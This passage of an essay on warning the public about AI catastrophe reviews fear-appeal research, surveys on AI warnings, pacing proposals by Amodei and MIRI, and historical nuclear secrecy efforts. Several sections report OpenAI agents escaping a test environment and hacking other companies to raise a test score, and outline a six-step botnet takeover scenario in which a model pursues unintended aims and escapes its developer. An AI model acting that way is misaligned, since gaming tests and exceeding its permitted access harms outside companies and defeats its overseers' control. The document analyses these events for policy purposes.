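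The effect was 0.43 for messages that included an efficacy message and 0.21 for those that didn't. This supports a weak version of Witte's theory, in which an efficacy message makes a warning work better, but not the strong version, in which a warning without one backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which frightening messages backfired on average. But in one of the studies they included, by Witte and Morrison, messages about safer sex had an effect of −0.32 on a group of teenagers despite including an efficacy message. With only 122 participants, that result could easily be due to chance.

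Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked at intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. They found that warnings were more effective when they told people that the recommended action works, but that telling people they were capable of doing it made no clear difference. However, they cite an earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, in which programmes that raised both beliefs had a much larger effect (0.98) than programmes that raised only the belief that the action works (0.38). Telling people they are capable may have made no clear difference because one reassuring sentence is too little to make them feel capable.

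Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used much stricter criteria. They accepted only experiments that varied the threat and the efficacy message independently and then measured behaviour, and they found six. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only if efficacy was high, and a stronger efficacy message worked only if the threat was high.

| | What it measured | Size | Effect of the threat with high efficacy | Effect of the threat without it |
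|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Intentions and behaviour | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Peters and colleagues | Behaviour only | 6 studies | 0.31 | No significant effect |

The first two rows are not independent, because they share many studies and Albarracín worked on both. The third row is the most relevant to anyone who wants action, but it covers only six studies. Together, the rows suggest that fear without a remedy can change what people think and intend but may do little to change what they do.

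There is also some evidence against making a warning as frightening as possible. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared moderately frightening messages with very frightening ones in 21 samples and found a difference close to zero (−0.05). Frightening messages worked about twice as well when they recommended a single action, such as getting a vaccination, as when they recommended a repeated one.

These results may not carry over to the risk of a global catastrophe. About 80 percent of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín concerned health. The 11 about the environment had an average effect of only 0.06, although Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 in a similar category. A tetanus vaccination protects the person who gets it whatever anyone else does, but writing to a politician about carbon emissions or AI will achieve almost nothing unless many others do the same, so it is harder to tell people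 truthfully that it works.

### Fatalism about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, because no individual can prevent it. In *Unstoppable Climate Change?* (2019), Adam Mayer and Keith Smith used surveys from many countries and found that people who thought nobody could stop climate change were less likely to have changed their behaviour or to be willing to pay to reduce it. Fatalism may have discouraged them, but people who don't want to pay also have a reason to decide that paying is useless, and researchers can't distinguish these explanations from this kind of survey.

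People can also agree with a gloomy sentence without being fatalists. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56 percent agreed that humanity is doomed. Some probably meant that nothing could help, but others may have been expressing anger at their governments for doing so little, and such anger is a common reason to join a protest.

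Experiments are better evidence about what a message does. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging action on climate change with 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a frightening text about the consequences of climate change. It raised the proportion of people willing to share information about climate change on social media by about 12 percentage points, more than any other method. Participants could also have real trees planted by working through a tedious task. None of the eleven methods made people do more of this work, and the frightening text made them do less. The text did not claim that disaster was certain, so the study does not directly test Dupuy's advice, but it is a good reason not to judge a warning by how many people share it.

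### Experiments and surveys on AI warnings

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap between words and actions in a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictional politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs, along with a promise to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none. Among those who read none, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made them slightly less willing.

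Across the whole survey, about 43 percent of people said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, and about 3 percent did. Part of the gap may be because people had to wait until the end of the survey for the link. The researchers couldn't tell which statement the signers had read. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the statements no longer had any measurable effect on policy views.

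*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk about human extinction. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

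The attendees had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. The survey also didn't cover whether anyone could prevent the catastrophe, or what the attendees did afterwards. It is still good evidence that a very bleak message can persuade a willing audience. The book's title may help, because it sounds like a prophecy but is a conditional forecast, and it suggests a remedy, which is that nobody should build it.

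*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that most people react badly to warnings that AI could end humanity, partly because they avoid thinking about their own deaths. Studies of frightening messages give this claim limited support. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that, when effects were measured on the same day, messages that mentioned death had a smaller effect (0.16) than those that didn't (0.34), but the margins of error overlapped. Mentioning death may therefore weaken a warning, but there is little sign that it reverses the effect.

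It may be better to begin with present harms. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports an experiment with more than 10,000 people. Stories about AI catastrophes made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but participants still worried more about job losses, bias and disinformation. In the summer of 2026, the US firm Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal focus groups. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as harm to children, then discussing incidents such as an OpenAI model escaping from its test environment, and only then turning to future catastrophes. However, focus groups are small, and liking a message does not mean people will act on it.

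A frightening scenario can also make people more hopeful about cooperation rather than resigned. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study with 42 participants, found that reading about an AI-driven conflict between nations raised the estimated chance of a robust joint pause in AI development by the United States and China from 13 to 19 percent. The sample is far too small to settle whether such scenarios have this effect.

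None of these studies compared a warning that an AI catastrophe is certain with a warning that the same catastrophe is avoidable. Researchers could test this by changing one sentence of an article and counting how many readers of each version contact a politician. So far, the evidence gives some reason to expect Dupuy's method to work worse than warning of an avoidable danger and offering a believable remedy, and no reason to expect it to work better.

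### How to word a warning

A warning needs five things, which also make it harder to mistake for fatalism. Take the sentence "Superintelligence is coming, and it will kill us all."

| What to include | What is missing from the sentence | What the writer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Will" claims certainty | A number or a range that she believes |
| Condition | It doesn't say what people are assumed to do | "If companies keep racing to build it" |
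| Deadline | It could refer to any century | "By 2040" |
| What would change the forecast | Nothing seems to matter | An action that would lower the risk, and evidence that would change her mind |
| What the reader can do | Nothing | One specific request |

With invented numbers, the new version might read:

> If companies keep racing to build superintelligence, I think there is a 60 percent chance that it will kill nearly everyone by 2040. If the United States and China stopped their companies until they knew how to control it, I think the chance would be about 15 percent. I would worry less if researchers could reliably tell when an AI was deceiving them. I hope you will write to your representative this week and ask whether they would support a US-China agreement to stop. One letter won't achieve much, but politicians notice when thousands of people write about the same thing.

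The second sentence is both a forecast and an efficacy message, since the fall from 60 to 15 percent shows readers that the agreement would work. The request is for a single action because frightening messages seem to work better when people only have to act once. A warning for engineers would need a different request, such as refusing to start a training run until outside evaluators have tested the previous model.

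The new version is too long for a headline. A writer with room for only one sentence should keep the condition, as in "Superintelligence will probably kill us if companies keep racing to build it." Readers can look up the exact probability later, but they may not notice that a condition is missing.

### When the writer has little hope

Some people who write warnings privately expect the worst. Suppose a writer thinks that the chance of catastrophe is 95 percent if companies keep racing and 85 percent if governments stop them, and that governments have a 5 percent chance of stopping them. She may want to exaggerate the hope so that readers don't despair, or to follow Dupuy and call the catastrophe certain so that they take it seriously. Either way, she would mislead people who may rely on her when they decide whether to campaign, change careers or have children. Dupuy has also explained his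 approach in public, and anyone who knows that a forecaster calls disasters certain in order to prevent them has good reason to doubt her next forecast.

She can be honest without sounding like a fatalist if she explains where her pessimism comes from. An agreement would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 5 to 15 percent. She could say this triples the chance, but she should also give both figures, since "triples" alone sounds much more hopeful than she is. She is also pessimistic because she doesn't expect governments to act. That is partly a prediction about her readers, who may be able to influence governments, so she shouldn't present it as a fact about the technology.

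Admitting that a remedy might fail does not seem to make a warning ineffective. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which a frightening message cast doubt on its own advice, for example by telling people that they could catch HIV even while using a condom. The average effect was still positive, at 0.23. But the studies were small and tested remedies that mostly work, so they provide little evidence about warnings whose remedy will probably fail.

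If she thinks nothing would help, she shouldn't invent a remedy to make the warning more effective. She can still say which remedies she has rejected and why, so that someone who knows more can check.

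## Turning a warning into a proposal

A warning meant to persuade readers to support an agreement is only useful if somebody has worked out what the agreement would do. That is easier when the warning describes how the harm would happen.

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, apparently to get a better score on the test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His scenario needs roughly six things to happen:

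1. A company uses its best AI model to build a better one, so progress speeds up.
2. The new model becomes good enough at hacking to break into most computers.
3. It pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.
4. It gets out of the company's own systems.
5. It takes over computers whose owners haven't fixed their security flaws.
6. Businesses and public services that depend on those computers stop working.

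A proposal should break at least one of these steps. It also has to say who would do what, and how anyone could tell whether it had worked. Here is a modest example, with invented numbers, that is aimed at step 5:

| Part of the proposal | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | The US Congress |
| Action | Pay programmers to fix the flaws that AI models find in the 500 most widely used free programs |
| Step it breaks | Step 5 |
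| Expected effect | A botnet could take over 10 percent of computers instead of 30 percent |
| Cost | $1 billion a year |
| Side effects | Attackers could study each fix and use the flaw against people who haven't installed it |
| Sign that would end it | Testers with the best AI models find no serious flaws for two years |

The expected effect is a pair of conditional forecasts. People often leave out the last row, but without it a temporary measure may continue indefinitely or end when politicians lose interest.

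An intervention can prevent a harm, delay it, redirect the technology or help people adapt. Governments could try to prevent the botnet by banning the training of any model that could create one. Requiring companies to wait before using each new model to build the next would only delay it. Companies could redirect their work towards models that give advice but can't act on the internet by themselves. People could adapt by fixing software and keeping offline backups, which limit the damage even if a dangerous model exists.

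These approaches can support each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the July hacking, Sam Altman of OpenAI said developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden" against the new capabilities. The purpose of such a delay is adaptation, so anyone judging it should ask how many flaws people could fix in that time.

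### When a campaign will probably fail

Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a treaty would cut this to 12 percent. A campaign for the treaty has a 0.1 probability of success. If the campaign fails, it adds half a percentage point to the risk, perhaps because companies hurried to finish before a ban or because one political party came to see caution as its opponents' cause. The expected reduction in risk, in percentage points, is

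0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35

So the campaign is worthwhile on these numbers, even though it will probably fail and leave everyone slightly worse off. But a small change to any one of them can reverse the answer:

| What changes | Calculation | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.35 |
| The probability of success is 0.05 | 0.05 × 8 − 0.95 × 0.5 | −0.075 |
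| A failed campaign adds a full point | 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 1 | −0.10 |
| The treaty cuts the risk only to 16 percent | 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 0.5 | −0.05 |
| A failed campaign does no harm | 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 0 | 0.80 |

The campaign breaks even when its probability of success is about 5.9 percent. Hardly anyone could reliably tell a treaty with a 5 percent chance of success from one with a 10 percent chance, so campaigners may do better to reduce the harm that failure would cause. If they can eliminate that harm, for example by recruiting supporters from both parties, a campaign that takes few resources is worth trying however unlikely it is to succeed.

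The calculation also assumes that governments would never adopt the treaty without the campaign. If they had a 6 percent chance of doing so anyway, the campaign would raise the risk from 19.52 percent to 19.65 percent. Even a campaign that helps may not be the best use of people's time. A weaker measure that cuts the risk only to 18.5 percent, but has a 50 percent chance of adoption and does no harm if it fails, would lower the expected risk by 0.75 percentage points.

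### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, which is step 1 of the botnet scenario. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance ..." for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures soon after the letter appeared and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

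The letter identifies an actor, the US government, but is vague about almost everything else. The signatories asked for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet or say what would make slowing down necessary. This vagueness probably helped them get so many signatures, and the endorsement of companies that were still racing each other.

Preparing to slow AI down can still be valuable, though the preparations help only if governments use them. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that governments will one day try to slow AI, and that better tools, such as ways to check what a rival's data centre is doing, would raise the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5. If success cuts the risk by 8 percentage points, the tools reduce the expected risk by 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) × 8 = 0.72 percentage points.

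By the end of November, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This begins to address the international part of the request, but a hotline would provide no way to confirm that anyone has slowed down.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published his first essay in September, soon after Coxon's resignation. He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

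He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. But he wrote that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk.

At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight, but none of this is legally binding, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

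Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, went further and outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would have five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or testers it licenses, would test the models and could block their training or release.
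- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could make the wait longer.
- Models that reached certain levels of capability could not go ahead unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without people understanding or taking part in the process. Amodei said Anthropic would on its own try a 14-day version. It had also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security.

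Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these measures would gain, using a computer model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, where he works. He estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model, so their results are not independent of Lifland's. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

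A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, which falls short of the one or two years Amodei wanted. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, the agency would have to require a wait of nearly six months to gain one year. It could do so under his plan, but he doesn't say what should persuade it to.

Lifland estimated that postponing pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous AI by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Amodei was describing how far the postponement might set Anthropic back in the race. Anthropic also wanted time to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal, which could reduce the risk even if it didn't delay dangerous AI.

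Congress has not passed such a law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a similar appeal on the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A law may have a better chance from January, when Democrats take control of both houses, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it.

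### The draft international agreement

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published the full text of a proposed agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead it. Countries that joined would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Developers would have to declare runs above 10^22 and let inspectors monitor them.

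Inspectors can't watch every computer, so the draft concentrates on specialised AI chips, which very few companies can make. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly half a million dollars in 2025. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. Sixteen of them would therefore take

10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

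or about five years, to complete a banned run. Someone could cheat with a small hidden cluster, but only very slowly.

This protection weakens as researchers find more efficient methods. If they tripled efficiency every year, a run that needs 10^25 calculations today would need about 10^24 in two years. The draft therefore allows the limits to be lowered later and restricts research that could make superintelligence easier to build. Governments would have to decide which ideas are too dangerous to study, and some safety research might suffer. Tice and colleagues trained models to test the effect of stories about hostile AI. Each model needed about 2.3 × 10^22 calculations, so even those small models would have been subject to monitoring.

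Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, by sabotaging or attacking a data centre. The draft's supporters accept that it would mean giving up useful AI, ending America's lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and making some abuses of government power easier. They still prefer this to a race to superintelligence. No government has adopted the draft, but Lifland and his colleagues cite it as one example of the deal they want. They want the United States to pause AI research and development first, partly to convince China that it is serious.

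| | Employees' letter | Amodei's November plan | MIRI researchers' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | US government | Congress and a federal agency | The United States, China and others |
| Action | Help develop tools for slowing AI | Tests, evaluators, power to block training, a waiting period | Ban large training runs and track chips |
| Steps it breaks | None yet | Mainly 1, 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |
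| Expected effect | Makes a later slowdown easier | The wait alone delays superintelligence by a few months | No superintelligence while the ban holds |
| Main cost | Research funding | Slower progress and outside scrutiny | Lost benefits of AI and large losses for industry |
| Side effects | Few | Rivals abroad could catch up | Abuse of power, leaked secrets, possible conflict |
| Sign that would end it | None given | None given for the waiting period | People learn to build superintelligence safely |

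### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would start with defenses in the botnet scenario. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt it. They prefer resilience, the ability of society to limit harm and recover from it. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a sender who is selling shoes from one who is stealing passwords, so they would improve the software that catches fraudulent emails instead of relying on the model to refuse.

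They have two main objections to restricting who can build powerful AI. Restrictions are hard to enforce, since one leaked model can undo them, and they concentrate AI in a few companies, so a single fault could affect everyone. Fixing software, by contrast, helps whether an attack comes from a rogue AI, a criminal or a foreign army, and people who disagree about superintelligence can all support it.

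But resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from, which excludes extinction. It also needs time, and if AI begins to improve very quickly, attackers may find flaws faster than hospitals and small businesses can fix them. The July hacking fits both views. It did little economic damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, but the agents reached other companies without anyone having to adopt them.

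Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how fast AI will improve and whether it could escape control altogether. Someone who is unsure could support both a waiting period and a large programme of software repairs. The MIRI researchers' draft is harder to combine with resilience, because it would also ban the more powerful models that might help with the repairs.

### Objections to a slowdown

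Competition with China is the most common objection. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China down in other ways, such as by restricting its access to chips. He estimates the lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A four-month delay fits within that lead, but the year or two he hoped for in September may not.

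Lifland concludes that the United States can't make the risk very small alone, because he thinks doing so would take many years of slower progress. An agreement with China would avoid this limit, but only if China wanted one and each side could check on the other. Export controls may make China less willing to negotiate, but they don't rule out an agreement. The United States restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union for decades and still signed nuclear weapons treaties with it.

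Critics on the right and the left warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks applied the term to Amodei's plan. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks AI needs regulation but wouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

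Parts of the plan don't fit this charge well. It would exempt companies that are far from the frontier, so it wouldn't burden most start-ups. Amodei also says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws "in most areas". But somebody has to decide the exceptions, and Anthropic would prefer some to others. Anthropic has also already admitted evaluators, so a law requiring them would create less new work for it than for a competitor that hasn't. These are good reasons for people without a stake in any AI company to write the details.

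Some critics doubt that the warnings are sincere. Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues more carefully that even if Amodei is sincere, he shouldn't set the pace, because his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when Amodei announced the delay in November. Investors evidently didn't expect caution to cost the company much, though they may simply have been pleased that it was improving its security. But a waiting period delays AI by the same amount whatever its proposer's motives. Sincerity matters more for voluntary promises, which a company can drop,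 and evaluators who can publish their findings make such promises easier to trust.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to companies slowing down together. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and good intentions are rarely a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

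Antitrust law still lets a company slow down by itself, and it generally lets competitors lobby together for a law that binds them all. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes several versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. In one, developers agree among themselves to pause, which raises the antitrust problem. Another largely avoids that problem because the law requires the pause.

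Other critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He calculated that if six more generations of Claude led to an uncontrollable AI, waiting 14 days each time would gain only 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop unconditionally. Amodei responds to calls for a pause by saying that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

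That leaves open what evidence would change his mind. If he and Häggström each forecast what would happen under the current pace, a 60-day wait and a complete halt, their forecasts would show where they disagree.

### Common failures

Some proposals are too vague to test. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic would postpone its next model again "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Nobody outside the company can tell what would satisfy it. Alaga and Schuett's scheme avoids this problem because developers would choose the tests in advance, and a company that failed them could resume only after meeting set safety conditions. Anthropic could similarly publish a list of attacks its security must withstand and let its embedded evaluators report the results.

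Proposals also tend to suit the people who make them. A company that expects to stay ahead may favour rules that let the leader continue, and one that sells AI may prefer to talk about resilience, since other people would do most of the work of building it. Such a proposal may still be right, but its fit with the proposer's interests is a reason to look for missing options. One check is to ask whether the proposer would support the same rule if a rival were ahead. Another is to ask what measure would reduce the risk but hurt the proposer, and why the plan leaves it out.

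A remedy can also do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011, more than 2,000 people died from the effects of evacuation and displacement, many of them elderly patients whose care was interrupted. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation. Evacuation protected some people, but many frail patients would have been safer staying where they were, at least until proper medical care was available for the move.

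The same question arises about enforcing a ban on superintelligence by attacking data centres, since some of them belong to countries with nuclear weapons. Suppose a ban would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20 to 12 percent, but enforcing it would add a 3 percent risk of an equally deadly nuclear war. The ban would still reduce the total risk by about 5 percentage points. But if the risk from AI were only 2 percent without the ban, enforcing it would make a catastrophe more likely even if the ban removed the AI risk completely.

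## What scientists who foresaw harm have done

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for England, proposed a way to control nuclear weapons in 1935, more than three years before anyone discovered nuclear fission. He had realised that if one neutron could make a nucleus release two more, the result might be a chain reaction powerful enough for an enormous bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes his plan for physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only with one another.

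Leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also suspected him of wanting money because he had patented the idea, although he had asked the British government to keep the patent secret. Szilard expected this reception. He wrote that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

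### The attempt to keep chain reactions secret

Szilard was in New York when news of uranium fission arrived in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough neutrons, and just two groups were trying to find out whether it did, one at Columbia University and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. When Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, to keep the work secret, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

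In February Szilard wrote to Joliot that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing, but Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication because he thought the majority should decide.

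At the end of March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists agreed to help, as did a group in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along with it.

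The Paris group refused to keep its work secret. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared that if others published first, they would lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. An American press release had also wrongly suggested that the main discovery was already public. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing.

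On 22 April the group published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, which began research programmes, and the paper may have encouraged Soviet physicists to do the same.

Weart calls this a disastrous failure, but success might not have changed much. German chemists had discovered fission, so German scientists would probably have measured the neutrons soon anyway. The paper also helped the countries Szilard wanted to win. One of its British readers, George Thomson, later led the committee whose 1941 report persuaded American officials that a bomb was feasible.

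Besides trying to hide the research, Szilard joined Albert Einstein in 1939 in warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible, and the US government set up a committee on uranium. Szilard hoped it would impose secrecy, but in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Leo Szilard held back his own paper on nuclear reactors, and Columbia asked Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for building one. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit, who sat on a National Research Council committee, set up a national system for withholding sensitive research. Journal editors sent him papers on fission, and his committee held back the sensitive ones, promising that the authors would eventually get credit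 from the date they had submitted them.

Breit succeeded partly because German troops were then overrunning France. He also had an official position, which Szilard lacked, and he needed only American journals to agree. But his system didn't hold back the weapon's development, because it kept results from Germany while Americans used them to build a bomb. The absence of fission papers in American journals also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who warned Stalin in 1942 that the United States must be working on a bomb.

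### The Franck Report

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and the bomb was nearly ready. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson about what would happen next. In the "Franck Report" (1945), named after their chairman, James Franck, they said they had a duty to speak because they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

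They predicted that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, since scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. Without international control, an arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after America revealed the bomb. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and within ten years they might have bombs that could each destroy more than ten square miles of a city.

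The committee proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, and offer to give it up if other countries did the same. An international agency could then ration uranium ore or track every pound mined. The committee didn't rule out using the bomb against Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

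The Franck Report also argued that if an agreement was hopeless, America should reveal the bomb as late as possible, so that its rivals would start work on their own later. Its case against a surprise attack therefore didn't depend on expecting a treaty. The committee admitted that other countries might already suspect the truth, and that hiding the bomb could make them more mistrustful.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), nobody is certain that Stimson ever saw the report. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save. He also thought that unless America used the bomb in this war, the world would not understand what to expect in the next one.

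Four days later, in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer advised the government that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They recommended direct military use, yet went on to disclaim any special competence in political and military problems. Szilard then organised a petition against bombing Japan before it had heard the terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. He and his allies collected 69 signatures in Chicago and 67 at another laboratory, but the petition did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

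The Franck committee's forecast of an arms race was good. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A demonstration might not have prevented the race, because Stalin had started a bomb programme in 1943 and had spies inside the American one. The United States proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected its plan.

The committee was also too late. On 1 June, ten days before its report was ready, an official panel had recommended using the bomb without warning. Secrecy rules prevented the committee from appealing to the public. After the war its members could speak more freely, and the committee became the basis of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published a censored version of the report in 1946.

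### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the atomic bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up its own attempt. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that he no longer had any reason to be there, so he asked to leave.

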